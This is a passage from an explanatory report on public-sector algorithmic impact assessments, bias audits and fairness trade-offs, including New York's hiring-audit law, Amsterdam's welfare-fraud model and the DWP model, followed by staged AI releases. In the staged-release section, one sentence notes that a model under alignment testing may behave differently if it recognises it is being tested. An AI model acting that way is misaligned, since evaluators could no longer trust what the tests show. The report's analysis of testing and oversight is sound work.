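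The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law. The audit also doesn't have to examine whether the tool picks good workers or how it treats older or disabled applicants.

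The four schemes differ in who does the work and what follows from it:

| Scheme | Who carries it out | Who can read it | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | The department | The public | Stricter duties |
| Article 27 of the AI Act | The deployer | A regulator | No set consequence |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to | Whoever the organisation allows | No set consequence |
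| Local Law 144 | An auditor whom the employer hires | The public | No set consequence |

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in late 2023 researchers had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. The students searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and asked employers to correct any mistakes. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

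These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether its use is covered. If an audit is missing, the employer may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be withholding the results. The study calls this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

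The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool.

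Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine for not publishing them is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. A published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more, so the fine may be the smaller risk.

Even the published audits have gaps, because the city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Small samples give unreliable ratios. Auditors omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups. The reason is sound, but it leaves the audits with the least information about some of the people employers are most likely to overlook.

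The law was also supposed to help job seekers avoid biased tools. Trained students often could not find the documents within half an hour, and the study found that no audit explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Employers do not have to offer an alternative to the tool unless another law, such as disability law, requires one, so most applicants can avoid the tool only by not applying.

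The one clear sign that deployment changed came from an employer that used automated tools elsewhere but told the researchers it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the law. The duty to audit can therefore discourage use even when nobody acts on the results. It is unknown whether this helped applicants, since human recruiters can be biased too and the law does not require anyone to audit them. The researchers could not tell whether the law had reduced discrimination overall. Their sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

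### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 in its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible for enforcement had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

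The 17 potential breaches are of particular requirements, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. They are still worrying, because the department was checking companies that had published an audit, which were probably more careful than average. The potential breaches concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

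The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, operators misdirected 75% of them. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints and stronger reviews of bias audits. It declined to research why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. These refusals make its reply unconvincing, because most test complaints were misrouted, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are following the law.

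*Null Compliance* states that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the department was allowed to enforce the law proactively but rarely did. Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff and that its commissioner is taking an interest in algorithmic decisions.

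The New York evidence therefore tests only a weak version of the duty. It shows that publishing audits alone does little when employers decide whether the law covers them and the regulator seldom checks. It leaves open what the audits would achieve if the regulator looked for missing ones or the law set a minimum ratio.

### Canada's AI Register

Canada's directive avoids some of these weaknesses because assessment results lead to specific duties and a central office oversees compliance. To find out whether the directive changes systems, a researcher would need to know which ones have been assessed under it. The government's first AI Register, a public list of its AI systems released in November 2025, looked like a good place to check.

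Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, and many did routine work such as searching, translating and summarising documents. About 44% were still in development and 39% were in use. Das and colleagues noticed few completed impact assessments among the entries. They also cite an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a government assessment that the public could read.

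The 4% needs the same caution as the low numbers in New York. A program that translates internal documents makes no decision about anyone, so the directive may not require an assessment of it. We cannot tell how many departments ignored the duty without knowing how many of the 303 tools needed an assessment. A department may also have done a careful assessment but not published it. That would be less serious than doing none, but outsiders cannot tell the difference, and people affected by the system cannot read the assessment or object to it.

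Individual entries are more troubling than the totals. Canada's border agency uses a program called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing on how officers check its matches. That check matters a great deal when a traveller's name resembles someone else's. The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a publicly criticised tool that the immigration department has used to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. The department may have listed it under another name, but someone searching for Chinook would not find it.

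Das and colleagues studied descriptions of systems and found that they tend to cover what a system can do and how much time it saves, but often leave out its errors, the training its users need and how they should review its output. An outsider would need the missing details to judge whether an assessment had any effect. Because the study did not examine how officials use the systems, it cannot show that officers lack training or that a system makes bad decisions.

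A list that depends on organisations reporting their own systems will also have gaps. New York City lists the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and a state audit criticised the city for relying on the agencies to report them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### San José's camera pilot

A case in San José, California, shows in more detail how an assessment can affect a decision. In July 2023 the city council told staff to study whether image-recognition software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. City employees then drove a vehicle with a camera through one district and gave the footage to companies, which used it to train software to detect potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegally dumped rubbish, as well as tents and vehicles that people were living in. Other cities already used cameras to find potholes, but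 city officials and housing advocates said no US city had tried to detect homelessness this way, according to Planetizen's *San Jose Is Training AI to Identify Homeless Camps*.

The city's privacy office expected objections. It worked with Data & Society, a research institute, on an impact assessment that would let local organisations comment before the city adopted the technology more widely. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that residents feared the city would use the detections to punish people who had nowhere else to live. They asked whether the purpose was to enforce parking rules, improve safety or connect people with services. Some asked why the city was not doing more about high rents and long waits for shelter.

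While the assessment was still under way in 2024, the *Guardian* published a front-page story about the pilot that raised many of the same concerns. The public reaction was fierce, and the city soon dropped the work on tents and lived-in vehicles and concentrated on road safety.

Young and Kneese conclude that the newspaper story influenced the city more than the assessment did. They work for the institute that ran the assessment, so they had no obvious reason to play down its influence. But nobody knows what the city would have done without the story, because the assessment had not finished. The assessment also seems to have influenced the outcome. Residents had raised road safety as a priority during it, so when the story put pressure on the city to change the pilot's aim, the city already had an alternative with some public support.

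City staff told Young and Kneese that the story might have caused less alarm if the assessment had been public from the start, since the assessment dealt with some of the same concerns. Young and Kneese recommend publishing early findings, while keeping some sessions private for the people most at risk. They also recommend reporting directly to senior officials and working with journalists, though they acknowledge that working with journalists has a drawback. Assessors usually need the deployer's cooperation to see the system, and a deployer that expects them to brief reporters may not give them access.

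To take part in an assessment, people also need to know about it and have time for it. Cities sometimes use complaint records instead, but a Data-Smart City Solutions article on San José's street detection notes that these records show where residents report problems, which may not be where all the problems are. People who live in vehicles, for example, have a reason not to call the city about where they are parked.

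### Are assessments just paperwork?

Critics usually object that assessments are paperwork done by people who want the project to go ahead. In Canada the department answers questions about its own system, and in the EU the deployer will do so. New York requires an independent auditor, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued in 2021 that companies will always have considerable discretion in an assessment, because only they have the necessary information. Their incentives may then lead them to treat it as a way to avoid liability.

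In-house expertise does not solve this problem. Canada's questionnaire would have required Robodebt's planners to state whether they needed new legal authority, but they could have given the same answer they gave the cabinet.

Critics also object that an assessment can measure the wrong thing. Emanuel Moss and colleagues argued in a 2021 report for Data & Society that the "impacts" in an assessment are only stand-ins for the harms people suffer and can differ from them. New York's ratios, for example, could meet the four-fifths rule even if an employer's tool rejected good candidates of every race and sex at the same rate.

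Finally, most assessments cannot stop a deployment. Young and Kneese describe assessment as largely procedural, and note that organisations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to residents' concerns. In this respect, the assessments resemble the US environmental impact statements they derive from.

Defenders reply that an assessment can be useful even if it does not change the decision at the time. Selbst saw documentation as a separate benefit, because lawmakers can learn from a record of what companies considered and tested. This is a good argument when the record is public, but Robodebt's early warnings became public only after a Royal Commission used its legal powers to obtain them. If the department had published a signed answer about its legal authority in 2015, welfare groups could have challenged it before the scheme expanded, and a false answer would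 have been easier to trace to whoever gave it.

The argument is weaker when the organisation controls who sees the record. New York's experience also suggests a record can discourage people from looking for problems, because an employer that never commissions an audit has no bad result to hide. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal agency has promised to protect employers from liability for what they publish under such a law. Such protection might lead to more honest audits, but it could also deprive rejected applicants of evidence they need to sue.

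Young and Kneese also see delay as a benefit, since it gives city staff time to hear objections and reconsider. The benefit depends on whether anyone uses that time and on what is being delayed. A slower rollout protects people living in vehicles, but it also delays software that finds potholes. If the scores are right, Canada's levels are a reasonable response because they reserve the most demanding checks for the highest-scoring systems.

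San José gives some evidence only for the third benefit, a place for people to object. Residents there raised the main problem before the newspaper did. But the assessment had no way to make senior officials respond, such as a rule requiring them to answer each objection in public before the pilot could continue. Such a rule would make objections harder to ignore, though it would not guarantee a good decision.

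Canada could test the effect of its scheme with little extra work. Departments already complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, but the guide tells them to publish the later version as the final result. If they published both, anyone could see which answers had changed, whether a department had added safeguards or only revised its scores, and which projects had never reached a second assessment.

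## How are trade-offs found before deployment, and who settles them?

An institution can find many of a system's trade-offs before deployment by testing it on real cases, comparing it with the process it would replace, and consulting the people it would affect. These methods can show who would bear the system's errors, but someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable. The project team often decides, because the choice looks like a technical setting.

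Smart Check, Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model, shows in unusual detail how trade-offs are found through testing and how they are settled. The city gave several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share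 of its investigations. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, not catching as many fraudsters as possible, because applicants who receive too much have to pay it back. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each piece of information affects the risk score. Any application that scored above 0.56 would go for further investigation. A person would still check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the decision,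 according to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register.

The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. City staff had judged which of those cases deserved investigation, so the model could learn their prejudices along with their expertise. The cases were also unrepresentative. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

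In May 2022 the city tested the model for bias by having it score applications from the previous year. Experts rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

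The team tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones. It did the opposite among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western applicants and errors. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

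The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few institutions do before they automate a process. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's bias.

In autumn 2021, the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022, two months before the first bias test, the council objected to the experiment itself and called for it to end. It argued that scoring every applicant was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

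In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were right about as often as theirs. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for a flag too low and could easily have fixed that. Lighthouse found the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, since a pilot of this size contains few wrongly flagged people from any one group.

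The project manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that the pilot was over. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, a rough figure because existing staff did much of the work. If the projected savings had been real, they would have covered the cost in under three months, so the attempt was a reasonable financial risk. The public register lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry still includes the claim that the model can pick out applications for investigation better than staff can.

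With the model gone, caseworkers went back to screening applications, in a process that the city's own test had found to be biased.

### Why some trade-offs cannot be engineered away

The city had to choose a definition of fairness before it could test for bias, and different definitions gave different answers. Lighthouse Reports calculated four of them for the first version of the model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
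|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | People flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, out of those who did nothing wrong | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants when judged by its false discovery rate, because a larger share of its flags against them were wrong. It looks harsher on non-Dutch applicants by all the other measures. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it considered needless investigations a burden that the groups should each bear part of. Reweighting narrowed the gap on that measure but widened the gap in false discovery rates. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other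 applicants, a difference the city had not checked.

A dispute over American courts had already shown why such measures conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It found that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. The program's developer replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, because an equation connects the quantities they were measuring:

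FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a welfare system, the terms mean:

- p, the base rate: the share of a group whose applications contain an error
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged applications that do contain an error
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of applications with an error that the model misses
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of applications without an error that the model flags

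The equation follows from counting people. Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.4 for each of two groups of 1,000 applicants. In the first group the base rate is 10%, so 100 applications contain an error. The model catches 60 of them and misses 40. Because only half of its flags are right, it also wrongly flags 60 applications. The other 900 applications contain no error, so the false positive rate is 60 out of 900, or 6.7%.

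In the second group the base rate is 5%. The model catches 30 of 50 errors and wrongly flags 30 of the other 950 people, a rate of 3.2%. An honest applicant in the first group is therefore twice as likely to face an investigation, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. Amsterdam's measure, the share of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged, gives a similar result, with 6% in the first group and 3% in the second.

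The city could make the two false positive rates equal, but only by giving up something else. It could wrongly flag more people in the second group, about 63 instead of 30. If it caught no more errors, only 32% of its flags in that group would be right. Or it could flag fewer people in the first group. If half of those flags were still right, it would catch only about 28 of that group's 100 errors instead of 60.

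*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. With one threshold for everyone, their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the threshold for the second group raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, almost equal to the first group's. But nobody in the first group is better off, and almost three times as many innocent people in the second group are flagged. By Chouldechova's equation, the share of flags in the second group that are correct also falls, from 68.5% to about 54%.

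Chouldechova showed only that the measures cannot all be equal when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in writing that reducing bias by one definition will "always" increase it by another. A model with better information can make fewer mistakes about everyone, and that may narrow several gaps at once. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* describes a researcher's 2020 study at the City of Amsterdam, which likewise concluded that the trade-off between group fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the data. The study also cautioned that formulas for making models fairer do not always work as intended, so the city had some warning before the pilot.

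The base rates may be wrong. Amsterdam's only evidence of how many applications contained errors came from its own investigations. If investigators checked migrants' paperwork more closely, they would have found more errors there, and the difference between groups would partly reflect that extra scrutiny.

Equal rates don't guarantee that a group is well treated either. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false positive rate falls if more low-risk people enter the pool, even when the number of wrongful decisions stays the same. Amsterdam's false positive share has the same weakness. More simple applications from Dutch students, for example, would have made the figure for Dutch applicants look better without sparing anyone an investigation.

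### Comparing a system with the people it would replace

Both Smart Check and the caseworkers had biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the journalists that stopping it was "a bit like no decision", because many of the objections to it also apply to the human process. The ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a single model applies its mistakes to everyone, while caseworkers differ from each other. But this doesn't make the caseworkers' errors acceptable, and the city had made no systematic attempt to correct them.

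Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council drafted in 2024, describes a planned pilot that would add random checks to the usual checks on suspicious cases. Random checks are useful because caseworkers otherwise learn only about the people they already suspect, and cannot find out which other applicants they should have checked.

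How well people work with a model also varies. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that judges making bail decisions often overrode an algorithm's recommendation, and that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Human discretion worked much better in child protection, where two randomised trials also give some idea of what is lost when a good system goes unused.

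Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied one US county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

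The teams used the score but did not simply follow it. Their notes suggest that it saved them time searching a family's history and let them focus on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Black children with low scores also faced fewer investigations, with no detectable increase in harm, though they made up a small part of the sample. Gaps in harm between groups roughly halved, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance.

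In the other trial, supervisors in Northampton County received a risk score for some of 4,752 referrals (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps widened. Supervisors with the score also placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, which is a serious harm if the score is wrong about them.

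Grimon and Mills note that some US states have held back such tools for fear of bias. If the 21% figure holds elsewhere, that caution leaves some children with injuries a tool could have prevented. These injuries are easy to overlook because a wrongly accused parent can complain, but nobody can point to a particular child whom the missing tool would have protected.

This is a good argument for testing such systems, but a weak one for Smart Check. The child-protection tools improved outcomes in randomised trials, while Smart Check flagged more people for investigation and was no better at choosing them. Amsterdam's pilot also had no control group, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' initial screening.

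### Adding up costs and benefits by group

A cost-benefit analysis lists a system's likely gains and losses and compares the totals, usually in money. Breaking the totals down by group shows who gains and who loses. With Smart Check, the city would have gained a projected €2.4 million and some applicants would have been spared debt, while others would have been investigated needlessly. A single total could have hidden that most of those needless investigations fell on one group.

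The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published figures that allow part of such an analysis. It uses a model to find possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. An official reviews each request the model flags. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model flagged different groups with how often officials then rejected the request, which DWP counts as a correct flag:

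| Group | Flags, relative to comparison group | Correct flags, relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 times as likely | 0.97 times as likely |
| Ages 16 to 24, compared with 35 to 44 | 1.67 times as likely | 1.21 times as likely |
| Ages 55 to 65, compared with 35 to 44 | 2.80 times as likely | 0.58 times as likely |

For non-UK nationals, two definitions of fairness conflict. A flag against them was about as reliable as one against a UK national, so the model was fair in the sense COMPAS's developer meant. It was unfair by Amsterdam's measure, because non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. For people aged 55 to 65, the model looks unfair by either measure, because it flagged them more often and was right about them less often. Better training might fix that without a trade-off elsewhere.

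DWP said it would retrain the model but kept using it in the meantime, on the grounds that the harm was small. The median delay for people whom an official later approved was one day. That is much less intrusive than a home visit from an investigator, as in Amsterdam, and is a fair reason to tolerate more wrongful flags. But the median leaves out people whose honest requests an official wrongly rejected, because DWP counts those flags as correct. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK, looked into the nationality concerns and took no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

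The benefits are also uncertain. DWP found that the model was 2.9 times as good at identifying fraud as random sampling of requests. But in a letter to Parliament in December 2025, DWP put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. It argued that its wider controls had indirectly saved much more.

An institution can measure effects by group only if it knows who belongs to each group. Too few of the people flagged by DWP's model had answered DWP's optional questions about race, disability and similar characteristics, so DWP could test only one legally protected characteristic, age. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* describes how DWP published its analysis only after pressure from a parliamentary committee.

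Even complete figures would not settle the matter. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who wrote a report on fairness methods for the Dutch human rights institute, argues that these methods can measure a difference between groups but cannot show whether it is justified. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts also questions whether fraud models are worth what it costs to build and maintain them properly, when preventing fraud might work better.

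### Asking the people affected

Someone who has never claimed benefits may misjudge how much a wrongful investigation matters to someone who depends on them. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes a test of this with more than 3,200 people in the US and UK. Participants chose between waiting perhaps eight weeks for a human to decide a benefit claim and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit claimants were less willing than other people to accept the AI decision.

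People who did not claim benefits overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants guessed the other group's views without this bias, according to an earlier version of the study, *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024). Telling participants that they could appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly.

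The choices were hypothetical, so they may not predict how people would react to a real system. Still, the study is a good reason to ask claimants directly, because an official's sympathetic guess is likely to be wrong in a particular direction. It also shows a weakness in surveys of the whole public. If most respondents don't claim benefits, the average mainly reflects the views of people who would never be subject to the system.

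In a citizens' assembly, residents selected by lot hear evidence, question experts and discuss an issue over several days before making recommendations. This suits questions that testing cannot answer, such as how many needless investigations a city should accept to keep one person out of debt. But about 35,000 of Amsterdam's more than 900,000 residents receive welfare, so an assembly of 100 people would include about four recipients. Organisers could reserve extra seats for recipients, or ask them to meet separately first and present their views.

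People may still disagree after discussing a trade-off, and agreement would not prove them right. A forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, but there is no comparable way to check whether an assembly chose the right balance between wrongful investigations and missed errors.

Consultation also matters little if the institution can ignore the answer. Amsterdam's Participation Council changed some of the model's inputs, but it could not stop the project or force a vote on it. The residents whom San José consulted about its camera pilot were in a similar position.

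### Success or failure?

Smart Check was arguably a success of cautious testing. Amsterdam measured the model's bias before it could harm anyone, compared the model with its own staff, ran a limited pilot, and stopped after nearly 1,600 applications because the results were bad. Robodebt's planners expanded their scheme without taking that care. Half a million euros is a modest price for avoiding a scandal like the one over Dutch childcare benefits.

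Critics think the city spent years on the wrong question. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised it informally, said it had used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend and still continued with "fundamentally a bad idea". He thought the question was whether a government may use people's past behaviour to judge what they will do. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, argued that questions such as what counts as bias, or when profiling is justified, should be settled through politics. The city told council members about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and did not ask them to vote on it.

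Both views are partly right. The pilot showed whether the model worked, and stopping it was the right response. But even a perfect result would not have resolved the Participation Council's objection to scoring every applicant when so few commit fraud. Comparing the model with caseworkers did not resolve it either, because the council had long thought the existing process was discriminatory too. The council wanted applicants to be treated with less suspicion, which neither the model nor the caseworkers offered.

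In 2019, before the city spent the money, council members could have debated whether to profile applicants at all. They could not have settled everything then, because nobody yet knew how the errors would be distributed across groups. It would have made more sense to vote first on whether such a system was acceptable in principle, and again before the live pilot, when they could consider the error rates for each group and the conditions for stopping. Elected members have had little say in Utrecht, as in Amsterdam. Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), a summary of an audit there, reports that the council received information about algorithms only in outline and that staff often failed to follow up on risks.

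Some campaigners want to settle the question nationally. Amnesty International has called for a ban on risk profiling by governments and wants public bodies to stop using such systems in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026). A ban would prevent another Smart Check, but it would also rule out systems that prove fairer than the staff they assist. If it covered only algorithms, caseworkers could still profile people by instinct.

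De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The Dutch benefits agency has done something similar since 2022, using an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a large childcare allowance and offering them a personal adviser before the debt builds up. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, and the algorithm had found most of them, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). A mistaken offer of help does much less damage than a mistaken investigation, so differences in error rates matter less. But the national audit office found in 2025 that colleagues who look for abuse could also read the advisers' notes, so parents who accepted help may have been giving investigators evidence against themselves.

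## What can a staged release detect?

A staged release can detect harms that are common, quick and visible among the people who already have access. It often misses harms that are rare or slow, that appear only once most people use the system, or that come from something users enjoy. Testing on more people helps with rare harms. For the others, a company has to measure something different or choose more carefully who gets the system first.

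### From employees to everyone

A company that runs a model on its own servers can widen access in five steps:

| Step | Who has access | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees | Obvious faults in everyday work |
| Vetted testers | Outside experts and partners | Ways to misuse the system or make it fail |
| Small randomised test | A small share of users, picked by chance | Differences in how people use and rate the new version |
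| Growing share | Perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then half | Rarer faults, and problems that depend on scale |
| Full release | Everyone | Harms that need wide use or a long time |

Even the first stage of a release, use by the company's own employees, can need safeguards. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass a set of alignment tests before employees could use it as a coding agent, and then restricted access for an initial period, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. A simulation like this puts nobody at risk, but a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

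What vetted testers find depends partly on who picks them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Testers who depend on the developer for access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results.

The third step is usually called an A/B test. Because chance decides who gets the new version, a difference between the two groups is probably caused by that version. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large A/B test at the online retailer Alibaba of an assistant that suggested diagnoses and solutions to customer-service agents. Agents with access worked faster and got higher ratings on average, but the assistant disrupted the work of some top performers, which the average alone would not have shown.

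### When a pause is a gate

A release gate is a decision point at which a company needs stated evidence before it widens access. Without that requirement, a pause only delays the release. Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check worked as a gate because the city used the results to decide whether to continue. Robodebt's pilots only delayed the scheme, because the department expanded it without properly evaluating them.

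To turn a pause into a gate, a company needs a measurement that could reveal the harm and enough time for the harm to appear. It should also decide beforehand which result would stop the release, because by launch day its staff have put months of work into the system and, if the results are mixed, can easily find reasons to trust the good ones. Someone needs the authority to stop the release, preferably someone whose own targets don't depend on the launch. The company also needs a safe version to return to.

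### GPT-2 and the problem of public weights

In the best-known early staged release of a language model, OpenAI published successively larger versions of GPT-2 rather than admitting more users at each stage. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media.

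OpenAI used the time to gather evidence. It gave four research institutions early access to study disinformation, extremist misuse, bias and ways to detect machine-written text. It also monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the first wave of press coverage, but they showed little technical skill and OpenAI found no sign that they were carrying out their plans. Research at Cornell University suggested that each increase in model size made less difference than the last to how well people could detect the text.

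This was reasonable evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about governments and organised criminals, who seldom discuss their plans on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The delay also depended on others not releasing similar models. Students at Brown University built and published one, partly to show that it was possible. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to do the same but decided against it after talking to researchers.

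Each of OpenAI's four steps was also permanent. A company can replace a model it hosts or cut off a user, but it has no control over copies of published weights. If OpenAI had found serious misuse, it could have held back the next size but not withdrawn the sizes it had already released.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) later set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. More open models are easier for outsiders to audit but harder to control. Downloading a model lets researchers study it closely but also lets users remove its safety filters. Restricting downloads to approved people is unreliable because they can pass the files on. Stability AI, for example, began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after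 12 days. A company that plans to publish weights therefore needs to gather its evidence before it releases them and keep them secure until then.

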